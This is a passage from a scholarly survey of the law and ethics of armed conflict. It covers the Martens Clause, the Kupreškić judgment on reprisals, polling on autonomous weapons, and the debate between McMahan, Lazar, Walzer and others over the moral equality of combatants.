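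Shahabuddeen's argument does use the public conscience. He argued that the Clause had already made conscience a legal standard, so judges had only to find out what it required and would not be turning public opinion into law. He looked for it in sources that "speak with authority", such as the General Assembly's first resolution, adopted unanimously in January 1946, and a 1983 resolution that condemned nuclear war as contrary to "human conscience and reason". He treated governments' votes as evidence of conscience and did not ask whether those governments believed the weapons were already illegal. The 1983 vote was not unanimous, however, and several governments that condemned nuclear war in general terms still relied on nuclear weapons for their defence.

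Judge Stephen Schwebel of the United States also dissented, but he did not think the law prohibited every use of nuclear weapons. In his dissent, which the Los Alamos Study Group (LASG) has put online, he concluded from the Clause only that the old principles govern weapons invented later. Almost nobody disputes this, and it is enough to bring autonomous weapons under the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

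### Reprisals and the Kupreškić judgment

Cassese had a chance to apply his theory as presiding judge in *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Six men stood trial over an attack on the village of Ahmići on 16 April 1993, in which Bosnian Croat soldiers killed Muslim civilians and burned their homes. The defence suggested that Muslim forces had been attacking Croats in the same way. The judges answered that one side's crimes do not excuse the other's, and went on to consider reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts done to make an enemy stop breaking the law.

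Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians, but the United States, France, India and several other states had not ratified it, so the judges considered whether custom bound those states anyway. In the extracts in the ICRC's *Charges*, they conceded that they could find no consistent practice to support such a rule. They relied on the Clause to give more weight to belief, which they found in military manuals, a 1970 General Assembly resolution and the many ratifications of Protocol I. They also noted that states at war had mostly refrained from claiming a right to such reprisals, with Iraq as the main exception. They concluded that a customary rule had emerged "due to the pressure exerted by the requirements of humanity", and that it bound even the few states that had once wanted to keep the option of such reprisals.

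The same judges rejected Shahabuddeen's reading, writing that international practice did not support treating humanity and conscience as independent sources of law. But they used the Clause to narrow an attacker's discretion under the rules on precautions. They thought that when an army makes repeated strikes, each with civilian harm in the grey area between lawful and unlawful, the cumulative harm might make the whole pattern unlawful even if no single strike clearly was.

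Critics have focused on the finding about reprisals. Greenwood thought the judges should have examined state practice more thoroughly. Some states had expressly denied that such a customary rule existed, and the United Kingdom had formally reserved the possibility of such reprisals when it ratified Protocol I in 1998. *Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* presents the judges as justifying a norm when their task was to identify one. This matters especially in a criminal court, because defendants should be able to know in advance what is a crime. But the finding did not change the law that applied at Ahmići, because Bosnia and Croatia had both ratified Protocol I and were already bound by its ban. The judgment shows that judges can reason as Cassese proposed, but it is poor evidence that states have accepted a rule allowing them to do so.

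### Dworkin's interpretive account

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher and longtime critic of Hart, offered an argument that does not depend on the Clause. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he held that stating the law means interpreting a practice. A judge looks for principles that fit most of what legislatures and courts have done and show it in its best moral light. On this view, if two readings fit the record about equally well, the morally better one is the law, and was the law before the judge ruled.

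Ronald Dworkin extended this view to relations between states in *A New Philosophy for International Law* (2013). He argued that consent cannot be the foundation of international law, because something else has to explain why consent binds. Custom has a similar problem. If a practice becomes law only when states follow it in the belief that it is already law, it is hard to see how the first states to believe this could have been right.

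Dworkin's alternative starts from a government's need to justify using force on its own people. The justification is weaker if the government leaves them exposed to invasion, or if nothing outside the state restrains it from abusing them. Every government therefore has a duty to accept feasible limits on its own freedom of action. Many codes might serve, so that duty does not settle which limits to accept. Dworkin added a principle of salience. When enough states, with enough of the world's people, have settled on a code, other states have a duty to join in, provided that doing so would improve the international order. On this account, distinction binds a state outside Protocol I because most of the world has settled on it and it protects people, whether or not the state has consented, expressly or by silence.

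In the case of the prison camp where the lights stay on day and night, Dworkin would say that "humane" has a correct application before any court rules. To find it, a lawyer would ask what principle best explains why states forbid beating and starving prisoners, and would probably conclude that the same principle forbids damaging their minds by depriving them of sleep. Lawyers often do argue like this, and the theory's ability to describe their reasoning is a real strength. The theory also limits what they can claim. A lawyer who claimed that the best reading of the Geneva Conventions forbids all killing would fail the test of fit.

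The theory is less successful against Raz's objection. Two armies turn to law because they cannot agree on what is right, and if each must use its own moral judgment to discover what the law is, they will have the same disagreement about the law. Dworkin could reply that a right answer exists even when people dispute it. That may be true, but an officer holding a prisoner needs an answer that the prisoner's own side will recognise.

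### Two professional cultures

In *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (2013), the American philosopher of law David Luban described this disagreement among lawyers who work with the rules every day, distinguishing two professional cultures. Military lawyers begin with military necessity and assume that any regulation of war has to accommodate it. Humanitarian lawyers, many of whom work for the ICRC, human rights groups or tribunals, begin with human dignity. Military lawyers tend to call the field the "law of armed conflict", while humanitarian lawyers tend to call it "international humanitarian law".

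Military and humanitarian lawyers could both cite the 1899 preamble, in which the delegates wrote that they wanted to diminish the evils of war "so far as military requirements permit". A military lawyer takes this to show that the drafters had already balanced humanity against necessity in each rule, so that a further appeal to "humanity" would count the same consideration twice. A humanitarian lawyer emphasizes the purpose of diminishing the evils of war, and reads the Clause as an instruction to keep pursuing it in cases the drafters did not have time to cover.

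Luban found that the two groups also disagree about which sources could settle such an argument. Military lawyers give most weight to what states do and have formally accepted, while humanitarian lawyers give more weight to judgments like Kupreškić, UN resolutions and the ICRC's studies. In 2006, the chief lawyers of the US State and Defense Departments objected that the ICRC's study of customary law relied too much on documents such as military manuals and too little on what armies do in operations.

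This disagreement is awkward for Dworkin's theory. Both groups are interpreting the same practice, and both can claim that their interpretation fits it. They disagree about its moral point, and neither has a reason to defer to the other. The disagreement is also awkward for the positivist, because the two groups cannot agree even on which facts make a custom. Hayashi sees two visions of the whole field beneath the technical disputes. In one, states alone have authority over the law, and in the other, some norms bind states whatever they have agreed to. She doubts that either vision has overwhelming support.

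### Autonomous weapons and the principles of humanity

Autonomous weapons are a natural test because no treaty deals with them specifically. In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that they fail both parts of the Clause. It meant weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and it held that none yet existed, so its definition was narrower than the ICRC's, which covers landmines.

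According to the argument about humanity, treating people humanely takes compassion, which motivates a person to limit harm, and judgment, which shows them how. A machine has neither, and it also lacks the reluctance to kill that leads some soldiers to hold fire when the law would let them shoot. On this view, even a machine that made no mistakes would violate human dignity, because it could not understand the value of the life it was ending and would reduce its victim to data.

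The principles of humanity bind people who fight, so one can't infer that a commander acts inhumanely from the fact that his weapon has no compassion, since a rifle has none either. The argument therefore has to be about the decision to kill. A soldier with a rifle decides to kill a particular person, while the user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance to kill whoever fits a profile. Mauri defends this form of the argument. He suggests that our present understanding of humanity requires a person to deliberate each time a weapon applies lethal force to a human being, and that nobody wrote this down because, until recently, everyone could take it for granted.

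It is doubtful that everyone could. If the invading army had shelled the trench from ten kilometres away, the gunners would have killed men whom nobody had looked at or singled out, and no one would have called the shelling inhumane for that reason. Mauri himself accepts that the law does not require soldiers, human or otherwise, to spare a legitimate target out of pity. But the gunners do have a particular trench and moment in mind, and perhaps humanity requires at least that much. If so, it rules out some autonomous weapons, such as one that roams a province for a week looking for men with rifles, but allows others.

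Mauri reports that other critics think the existing rules already cover any problems these weapons raise. The United States told a UN meeting that the Clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it accepted that humanity and conscience were relevant to the moral discussion.

### Finding the public conscience

For the second limb, Human Rights Watch collected the views of experts, religious leaders, technology companies and governments. It also collected opinion surveys by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, the Open Roboethics Initiative, the polling company Ipsos and a national pollster in Belgium.

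| Survey | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | Americans | The "trend toward using" fully autonomous weapons | 55% opposed |
| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | Developing and using lethal autonomous weapons | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | Using autonomous weapons, with a note that the UN was reviewing their "strategic, legal and moral implications" | 56% opposed |
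| Belgium, 2018 | About 1,000 people | Whether Belgium should support efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons | 60% agreed, 23% disagreed |

When Ipsos asked again in 28 countries at the end of 2020, about three in five people were opposed and about one in five in favour. The consistency is impressive, although some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. A sample of a thousand people from 54 countries averages fewer than twenty per country. Carpenter also found that 73% of active-duty military personnel were opposed, but they make up well under one per cent of American adults, so a general survey reaches very few of them.

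Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes these weapons, doubts that polls can reveal the public conscience. In a 2017 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, he pointed out that the relevant public is the whole world, which nobody knows how to poll reliably. Answers also change with the wording of the question. Few respondents know much about weapons that were then mostly hypothetical, and opinion can change so fast that law based on it would change from year to year. Experts are not obviously better guides, since many come from the countries developing the weapons and work closely with the armed forces. Human Rights Watch concedes that polls alone are not enough.

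Experiments support Sparrow's point about wording. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported two experiments with American respondents. People became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might do so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed the weapons made more errors than weapons under human control, and found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition. Many respondents seem to object to these weapons for a reason that better engineering could remove, not the one Human Rights Watch gives.

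Sparrow proposes distinguishing the conscience of the public, which is a sum of opinions, from the public conscience, which is what people conclude after open and inclusive argument. Having to give reasons to strangers pushes people away from their narrow interests. The second idea of conscience is more attractive, but it is very hard to know when the argument is over. The UN talks are probably the closest governments have come to such a deliberation, and they have run since 2014 without reaching a common conclusion.

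The best case that a majority could still be evidence of a moral truth comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If 10,001 people each judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 49% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The argument therefore requires judgments that are independent and more likely right than wrong. Horowitz's results count against both conditions. A sentence about protecting American soldiers moved many people in the same direction, and whose soldiers benefit has little to do with whether it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill. Opposition that persisted under every wording, in countries with opposite interests, would be better evidence.

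The surveys are even weaker as evidence of a legal rule. On the reminder reading they are irrelevant, because custom depends on what states do and believe, not on whether citizens dislike a weapon. Cassese's reading gives more weight to belief, but he too meant beliefs, mainly those of states, about what rules should bind armies. A poll could count directly only if conscience is a source of law, as Shahabuddeen thought, and the pollsters asked the wrong question for that purpose, since a person can oppose using a weapon because it is expensive or unreliable. The Belgian respondents who wanted a ban may well have assumed that there wasn't one yet.

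Human Rights Watch asked states to negotiate a treaty, which fits this evidence better than the claim that the weapons are already illegal. It cited blinding lasers as the precedent. In the early 1990s campaigners described lasers designed to blind soldiers as contrary to humanity and the public conscience, and the ICRC publicised photographs of men blinded by gas in the First World War. States adopted a ban in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely. A lawyer advising a state that had joined the ban could then rely on the treaty, without having to judge what conscience required.

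## The view that law and morality diverge and for now must

States banned blinding lasers partly because people thought them wrong, but Jeff McMahan holds that the law of armed conflict can't always follow morality in this way. He agrees with the positivists that people make law for their own purposes, but he thinks they mostly discover morality. He thinks the law now permits serious wrongs and forbids some morally permissible acts, and that it should continue to do so until conditions change.

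McMahan set out this view most fully in *Killing in War* (2009). Philosophers call him and his allies revisionists because they reject the moral equality of combatants, which Michael Walzer defended in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In *Crying Havoc and (Re)claiming Rights*, Hedahl (2023) compares a theorist who missed the debate since 2009 to Rip Van Winkle, who slept through a revolution.

### The argument

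1. The same moral principles cover war and peace. War differs from other violent conflict in scale and complexity, but not in what makes it permissible for one person to kill another.
2. Outside war, the usual justification for deliberately killing someone is that he is liable to attack, meaning that he has lost, through his own conduct, his moral right not to be attacked.
3. People become liable through moral responsibility for a threat of unjustified harm. Posing a threat is not enough. A woman who fights off a man who is trying to murder her threatens him, but she loses no right by it.
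4. Just combatants who fight by permissible means are in the woman's position. The threats they pose are justified, so they have done nothing to become liable.
5. Unjust combatants therefore wrong them by killing them.
6. The law permits those killings, so it permits something that morality forbids.

In McMahan's example, a young Pole joins the army in September 1939 and meets a German infantryman in open battle. Each aims at the other, and the German shoots first. The law treats the two men as equals, but the German wrongs the Pole. He can't justify the shot as self-defence, because he put himself in danger by going armed into a country that his government was trying to conquer. A burglar who shoots a householder can't plead self-defence either, even if the householder had picked up a gun. The Pole was resisting an unjustified attack, so he kept his right to life and would have wronged no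 one by firing first. The German's shot also helped the invasion, and McMahan thinks that acts which support an unjust cause wrong its other victims too.

McMahan does not claim that the German deserved to die. If someone deserves harm, there is a reason to harm him even when it does no further good, but a person is liable to harm only when harming him serves a purpose, such as saving an innocent life.

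Liability doesn't require blame either. Suppose a careful driver's brakes fail and her car heads for a pedestrian, who can survive only by killing her. She did nothing wrong, but she chose to drive, knowing that cars occasionally go out of control, and he took no such risk. McMahan (2011) argues in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* that when one of two people must suffer a harm they can't share, and there is no other relevant difference between them, even very slight responsibility can determine who should suffer it. The German may have been nineteen and misinformed, which would make him less blameworthy, but he could still be liable.

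The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff objected to step 4 that just combatants also endanger people who have done nothing. A Polish battery that shells a German column on a village road may kill villagers, and the gunners are responsible for that danger. McMahan, in *Justification and Liability in War*, states the objection as being that his own test would then make just combatants liable too, so the moral equality of combatants would be true after all. He replies that nobody becomes liable by acting with justification. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, complains that McMahan's book does little to defend this principle. It needs a defence because the villagers have done no more than the Pole to lose their right to life.

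### What the law forbids to the just

Lawmakers could give combatants on both sides exactly the permissions that just combatants have morally. Both sides would then have the same rules and would have to respect the moral limits on just combatants. McMahan rejects this as an explanation of the present law, because that law also protects civilians whom just combatants might be morally permitted to kill.

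Suppose a financier talks his government into invading its neighbour, and only his loans keep the army supplied. He takes no direct part in hostilities, so the law protects him from attack. Yet he is far more responsible for the war's deaths than a conscript guarding a bridge, and killing him might end the war. McMahan's principles may morally permit the defenders to kill him. McMahan doubts that basic morality provides any foundation for the immunity of all civilians. He traces it to other sources, such as each side's interest in preserving its own society and the fact that killing civilians usually serves no military purpose.

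McMahan still thinks that a law permitting such attacks would be disastrous, however narrowly lawmakers drew it. Unjust combatants would claim the permission, probably more often than just ones, and just combatants would be tempted to overuse it. He thinks denying it to both sides matters more than giving it to just combatants for the rare occasions when they would be right to use it. So the law departs from morality in both directions, although the legal scholar Adil Haque argues that the gap is largely an illusion.

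### Why the rules should be equal for now

The criminal law distinguishes an attacker from his victim, but McMahan thinks it would backfire if the law of armed conflict did the same. Most combatants believe their war is just, and those on the unjust side are almost as likely to believe it as those on the just side. On 31 August 1939 the SS staged a Polish attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and the next day Hitler told the Reichstag that Germany was returning Polish fire. If the law had let only just combatants kill, a German infantryman who believed Hitler would have thought it allowed him to kill. In McMahan's view, an infantryman who suspected the truth would have been more likely to insist that his cause was just than to admit it was unjust and have to decide whether to fight.

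No authority could have corrected either man. A court in an assault case decides who started the fight, but a state that wages an unjust war can go on calling it just. Unjust combatants will therefore do whatever the law permits just combatants to do, and a law that gave the two sides different rights would fail to restrain them. It could also make them more dangerous, because soldiers who expected to be tried for murder merely for fighting would have less reason to surrender or to obey the remaining rules.

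This argument is convincing for human armies, but it depends on how people behave and may not hold for machines. McMahan supports equal rules because he expects unequal ones to produce more injustice, not because he thinks the law should simply keep the number of deaths down. He thinks that the laws of war should ideally aim at justice, as the law of self-defence does, and he would not want that law to count a mugger's injuries the same as his victim's.

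### Permitting a form of murder

If the German wronged the Pole by killing him, the law seems to permit something close to murder. McMahan assumes, for the sake of argument, that it is murder. He can't defend the law just by counting the lives it saves, because he believes that people have rights nobody may violate merely to get better results. He answers that permitting a murder differs from committing one. Someone who murders one person to prevent five other murders has killed an innocent person. Lawmakers kill nobody when they leave a form of killing unpunished because punishing it would lead to worse, and they create conditions in which people will violate fewer rights. McMahan admits that more needs to be said.

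Lazar's *The Morality and Law of War* discusses an example by the philosopher David Rodin that shows why. In an imaginary society, the majority sacrifices one member of an ethnic minority every year. When the authorities prevent the sacrifice, the minority suffers worse abuse, including more murders. Legalising the sacrifice would reduce the killing, and the lawmakers would have murdered nobody, but the law would still be an outrage. Rodin thinks rules that treat both sides equally sacrifice just combatants in a similar way, and that the law should permit soldiers to kill only people who are liable to be killed.

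Lazar points out that everyone knows in advance where the victims of the sacrifice will come from, while states that agree on equal rules can't tell which of them will later fight unjustly. The victim is also defenceless, whereas the Pole is armed and chose to fight. These differences make the killing of just combatants somewhat easier to tolerate in law but don't remove the objection, since the Pole never agreed to be killed by an invader.

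Rodin's alternative would be unworkable. Lazar argues that some soldiers on the just side will be liable and some on the unjust side will not, so a law that followed liability exactly could not simply favour one army. It would have to specify every permissible killing, or require soldiers to kill only the liable and leave them to guess who is liable. Such a law would give the Pole very little protection, because his killer would have no means of applying it.

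The philosopher Michael Otsuka starts from the same immunity as Rodin but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if it would be wrong to punish unjust combatants for killing just ones, then they have a moral right to kill, which consists in that immunity. McMahan replies that the law exempts them for practical reasons, mainly that it is hard to tell just combatants from unjust ones. A practical reason not to punish someone doesn't make what he did permissible. Vattel's debtor is in much the same position, since the courts can no longer force him to pay but he still ought to.

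### How the gap could narrow

McMahan (2007) argued that respect for individual rights requires people to try to remove the obstacles to better rules. As people remove these obstacles, the reasons for following some of the present principles will weaken and may disappear.

McMahan wants philosophers to work out in much more detail when war is justified, because he finds the rule in the UN Charter crude. Armies would then train soldiers in moral judgment about war as well as in combat. Even then, he thinks, holding soldiers legally answerable for fighting in unjust wars would burden them unfairly. He therefore wants states to write the improved theory into a detailed law on resorting to war and have an impartial court apply it, preferably before or during a war. Had such a court existed in 1939, a German conscript could have checked whether it had condemned the invasion of Poland. Once soldiers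 could rely on such rulings, lawmakers could begin to give the two sides different rights.

International courts have taken only small steps towards this. The International Criminal Court can try people for the crime of aggression, but only those in a position to control or direct what their state does. In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the International Court of Justice provisionally ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them. The order shows that a court can act during a war, but it is much less clear that soldiers would believe a court over their own government.

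In *Law and Morality in Humanitarian Intervention*, the philosopher Linda Eggert (2022) argues that international law is too indeterminate about the use of force for anyone to enforce the duty to protect human rights during military operations meant to protect them. She sees this indeterminacy as the obstacle, rather than the familiar objections to bringing the law closer to morality.

### Lazar's dilemma

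McMahan needs most unjust combatants to be liable to attack, because otherwise an army with a just cause could not fight without killing large numbers of people who have kept their rights. He also needs most civilians not to be liable, because otherwise that army could attack almost anyone. Lazar argues that McMahan's account can't meet both requirements.

On McMahan's account, even a gunsmith who legally sells a weapon with no idea what the buyer intends bears some responsibility if the buyer attacks someone with it. If a little responsibility is enough for liability, people who vote for an unjust war, pay for it or supply its army are liable as well, and the just side may wage something like total war.

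Now suppose liability requires a great deal of responsibility. Civilians are then not liable, but neither are many soldiers. Since nobody in a battle can tell which enemies are liable, combatants on the just side would inevitably kill many who are not, and could avoid wronging them only by refusing to fight. Lazar calls this contingent pacifism, the view that a just war is possible in theory but not in practice.

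He supports the dilemma with evidence about armed forces. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft, so very few of the crew directly threaten anyone. The American officer S. L. A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so. Historians have criticised Marshall's methods, but others have agreed that most soldiers are averse to killing.

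Many soldiers also have good excuses. Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion in both Gulf Wars. Governments hide the facts that would show whether a war is just, sometimes for legitimate reasons. And if almost everyone believes that soldiers may leave it to their leaders to judge whether a war is just, Lazar asks how a soldier can be negligent for believing it too. According to a figure Lazar cites in *Just War Theory*, as much as a quarter of an industrialised country's population may work in war-related industries, and many of those people don't have the conscripts' excuses.

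Lazar also accuses McMahan of a double standard. *Killing in War* treats civilians as liable to be killed only if they bear a high degree of responsibility, but treats soldiers as liable even if they bear minimal responsibility for a small contribution.

### Replies to the dilemma

McMahan answers that soldiers and civilians do differ, because a person's liability depends on several factors together. These include how much wrongful harm he is likely to cause, how far he could foresee it, what excuses he has, whether someone else is more responsible, and how much good it would do to harm him.

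A soldier who goes armed into a war zone is prepared to kill, and if he comes home without having fired, that is mostly luck. An aircraft carrier's planes could not fly without its support crew, who help them on purpose. Civilians contribute much less to a war, since a single vote almost never changes an election, taxes also pay for many good things, and one citizen's protest will hardly shorten the fighting. McMahan compares the danger from most civilians to the risk that ordinary drivers impose on him, and the danger from most soldiers to a driver who intends to run him over. Because soldiers know that they may kill, they also have a stronger duty than civilians do to find out whether their war is just.

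Killing civilians also seldom removes a threat. Bombing a town of taxpayers doesn't disarm the soldiers at the front. If it works at all, it works by frightening the survivors into giving up. McMahan suggests that people may need to be significantly culpable, not merely responsible, before they are liable to be used in this way.

These replies work well for voters and taxpayers but are less convincing for a worker who fills artillery shells, who may contribute more to the killing than a clerk in uniform does, and whose death would reduce the supply of shells. The replies also don't fully justify protecting civilians from unintended harm. Lazar notes that the law requires attackers to reduce such harm even when this exposes their own troops to more risk. If the civilians are liable, it is hard to see why combatants fighting for a just cause should accept that risk for them.

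McMahan concedes that some unjust combatants are not liable. He argues that if about 95 per cent were, a just combatant who knew only this could reasonably shoot at any of them, and the deaths of the other 5 per cent would be like civilian deaths beside a legitimate target. In his example, a helicopter crew finds a hundred people in enemy uniform and knows that one is a civilian whom the others have forced to wear it. The crew has only a gun and shoots all hundred, one by one. According to McMahan, this need not break the rule against intentionally killing the innocent, because the crew makes a reasonable mistake about who the civilian is, whereas a terrorist who kills a child knows that the victim is a child.

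Lazar had already rejected this sort of reply, arguing that someone who aims at a man's head and pulls the trigger intends to kill him. But even if McMahan is right about intention, the 95 per cent figure is a supposition. The proportion would vary from war to war, and if it were 60 per cent, the defence would be far weaker.

McMahan also argues that a harmless soldier in uniform is responsible for looking dangerous. He compares the soldier to a practical joker who pretends to be a murderer and whose victim turns out to be armed. Lazar answers that the joker is at fault, while many unjust combatants are not. If looking dangerous without being at fault were enough for liability, most just combatants would be liable too, which would restore the moral equality of combatants.

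Other philosophers have changed the theory more radically. Frances Kamm and Saba Bazargan argue that unjust combatants can be liable through complicity in what their army does, even if they contribute nothing to it. This would make the ship's cook liable. Lazar objects that the argument comes close to making membership in an army a reason to kill someone, and that many civilians are complicit too. Helen Frowe accepts much of what a low threshold for liability implies for civilians. Rodin and Larry May defend forms of contingent pacifism.

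In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar rejects an assumption that helps create the dilemma, namely that intentionally killing people who are not liable is permissible only to prevent an unusual catastrophe. He observes that McMahan held this view until recently. Lazar thinks such killing can be the lesser evil in ordinary wars too, as long as the victims are soldiers. Killing civilians is worse, partly because they are usually more defenceless and because attackers typically use their suffering to put pressure on others. This is a plausible way out, but it weakens the contrast between the German and the Pole. Lazar accepts that if just combatants may kill soldiers who have kept their rights, unjust combatants protecting their fellow citizens may sometimes do so too.

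### The charge that the theory is idle

McMahan argues that the German soldier should not shoot, but that the law should permit him to. Critics have called this view incoherent because it leaves a grave wrong legal, and irrelevant because it changes no rule.

An analogy of Lazar's helps revisionists. Suppose assault is so common in a society that the only way to limit deaths is to legalise every assault short of murder. People might agree to keep that law, but Lazar points out that this would not settle whether any of them should commit an assault. In the same way, a soldier can ask whether he should fight in a war even if no court will punish him. McMahan thinks that belief in the moral equality of combatants makes unjust wars easier to start, because it gives unscrupulous politicians willing armies. If he is right, changing what soldiers believe could prevent some wars without any change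 in the law.

McMahan also thinks that when law and morality conflict, soldiers should follow morality if it requires or forbids an act, but obey the law if morality merely permits what the law forbids. So the German should refuse to fight, and the defenders should leave the financier alone. Lazar replies that soldiers have duties to protect their comrades and their country, so morality might require them, not just permit them, to kill a liable civilian, and then by McMahan's ranking they should break the law. McMahan also needs to explain why soldiers should obey the law when morality permits them to break it. He suggests that breaches encourage further breaches by others, but as Lazar observes, that gives no reason to obey when nobody will find out.

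Eggert defends revisionism by analogy with a distinction the philosopher G. A. Cohen drew in debates about justice, between fundamental principles, which state what justice is, and rules of regulation, which people adopt for their effects. A voting age of eighteen is a rule of regulation. It excludes some sensible sixteen-year-olds and admits some foolish adults, but officials who tested each person's judgment would make mistakes and might abuse the power. Someone can consistently think that the rule treats a particular sixteen-year-old unfairly and that it should stay. Eggert argues that the morality of war and the law of armed conflict are related in the same way. The law can properly take account of ignorance and abuse, which don't change whether the German wrongs the Pole.

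This answers the charge of incoherence. It also gives the moral principles a use, because lawmakers need them to judge whether one set of rules is better than another. It is less help to a conscript in a confused border war who can't tell whether he is in the German's position or the Pole's. Lazar thinks that revisionists must tell him not to fight unless he is all but certain that his side is justified, because killing innocent people in an unjust war is such a terrible wrong. Hardly anyone is ever that certain, so this advice would rule out almost every war. McMahan agrees that the conscript must try hard to find out, and thinks that if he is in doubt, refusing is usually safer. But refusing can also be a serious moral failure, and Lazar gives Rwanda as the most notable case of a just humanitarian intervention that nobody fought.

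## The view that war needs rules of its own

McMahan treats equal rules for both sides as a compromise that better courts might one day make unnecessary. Several philosophers and lawyers think instead that equal rules are right for war, though for different reasons. Some believe soldiers on both sides have the same moral rights. Others believe only that people who are going to fight can't use any better rules, and they don't claim the killing is justified.

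### Walzer's soldiers

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer started from what he called the war convention, the customs, professional codes, laws and moral principles by which people judge how armies fight, and asked what those judgments imply. He observed that people blame Hitler for his war but don't usually blame Field Marshal Erwin Rommel for fighting in it, and that they admire Rommel for burning the order to kill captured commandos. It would be odd to praise him for fighting cleanly if every shot his troops fired was murder.

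Walzer thought that a soldier on either side gives up his right not to be attacked by letting his state make him into "a dangerous man". He also saw soldiers as victims, because conscription, propaganda and loyalty trap them in a war they did not start. Soldiers on both sides therefore have an "equal right to kill", while their leaders are responsible for the crime of starting the war. On this view, the platoon that attacked the trench did not wrong the eleven men it killed.

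Walzer (2019), in *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality*, explains that he never claimed such soldiers act "ethically". They act within their rights, though someone who does so may still be open to criticism. He nevertheless judges that they do nothing wrong, because they are not responsible for the war's injustice.

In *Limiting the Killing in War* (2012), the political scientist Janina Dill and the philosopher Henry Shue see no reason why being victims should make two people free to kill each other. They add that a soldier's decision to become dangerous may have been coerced or misinformed.

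McMahan objects to the idea that a person loses the right to life just by posing a threat. Walzer doesn't apply that idea to states, since he thinks an aggressor state gains no right of self-defence when its victim resists. McMahan asks why the opposite rule should apply to the two states' soldiers.

Walzer replied in 2006 that McMahan had described what individual responsibility in war would be if war were a peacetime activity. Real soldiers know little and are under heavy pressure from their states. These are good reasons not to blame many of them, but they don't show that soldiers have a right to kill. If kidnappers force a man to shoot a stranger, the man may be blameless, but the stranger has done nothing to lose his right to life.

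### Acting for a state

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that war is a relation between states, in which individuals are enemies only by chance, as soldiers. Collectivists about war conclude that the ordinary morality of killing applies to states and not to the people who fight for them. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in 2005 that acting together politically can change the standing of what each person does.

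McMahan answers that nobody has explained how people could give themselves permission to harm outsiders by forming political relations. If a gang of thieves adopted a constitution and elected a captain, householders would have just as much right to their property as before. If political relations did create such permissions, leaders would have them too, so a state could permissibly start an aggressive war, a conclusion collectivists don't accept.

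Some collectivists argue instead that soldiers are only instruments, who can neither judge a war nor stop it. McMahan points to the millions of combatants who died fighting the Nazis. He finds it absurd to hold only an abstract state responsible for those deaths, or only a handful of leaders who mostly gave orders and never killed anyone themselves. People are often morally required to make hard judgments and to answer for their mistakes, and he thinks this is especially true when they are about to kill.

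Kutz can avoid much of this criticism, because he claimed mainly that acting for a political community should protect soldiers from punishment. That claim supports the legal equality of combatants, but it doesn't show that the German soldier did the young Pole no wrong.

### From consent to contract

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that people who volunteer for an army give up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers, much as boxers permit each other to throw punches. If he is right, the ordinary morality of consent supports the same rules for both sides, and war needs no special principles.

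McMahan thinks it absurd to claim that a Pole who enlists to resist the Nazis consents to let them kill him. The Pole's uniform marks him as a target, but he may wear it to uphold a useful convention, much as a parent might draw a predator towards herself and away from her child. If wearing a uniform did signify consent, a Pole who refused on principle to consent to anything the Nazis did could fight honourably only without one, and the law would condemn him for it.

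Consent doesn't always make harm permissible. McMahan imagines a villain who has already wronged a man and then makes a false accusation to draw him into a duel. The man accepts out of a sense of honour but refuses to fire, and the villain kills him. The man's acceptance may mean the killing isn't murder, but it doesn't justify the killing.

The Israeli philosophers Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman developed a more careful version in *War by Agreement* (2019). They accept much of the revisionist account of what rights people would have without an agreement about war, but argue that states and soldiers have changed those rights by accepting rules that are fair and benefit everyone.

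States need armies that obey promptly to defend themselves. An army whose soldiers each investigated the justice of a war before fighting would be unreliable even in a just war. States therefore accept a system in which soldiers may leave that question to their governments. Someone who becomes a soldier gains the freedom to fight on orders and loses his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who are in the same position. Treaties, training and long practice show that states and soldiers accept these terms.

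The Pole accepts a general system that would have given him the same freedom if Poland had been the aggressor, and this doesn't require him to consent to anything the Nazis do. This answers McMahan's example better than the comparison with boxing does. The argument is harder to apply to a conscript who faces prison if he refuses, and harder still to civilians. A child in a village near the front has taken on no role, and it isn't clear that her government could give up her right not to die as a side effect of an unjust invasion.

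Benbaji and Statman can reply that a fair system may bind people who never chose it, and that the child benefits from the ban on attacking civilians and from having an army to protect her. But a small country beside an aggressive neighbour might be safer under a rule requiring the neighbour's soldiers to refuse to fight unjust wars. If Benbaji and Statman answer that those soldiers would ignore the rule, their contract depends on the same fact about soldiers that led McMahan to support equal rules for now.

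### A deadly serious convention

In 1975 the American philosopher George Mavrodes argued that the immunity of civilians is also a convention. If states had agreed to settle their wars by single combat between champions, sending in whole armies would have been wrong. They agreed only that armies would fight armies. Mavrodes thought this limit binds soldiers because states have adopted it and it reduces the killing.

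This seems to make killing a civilian rather like driving on the wrong side of the road. It also suggests that the duty to spare civilians ends once the enemy stops observing it.

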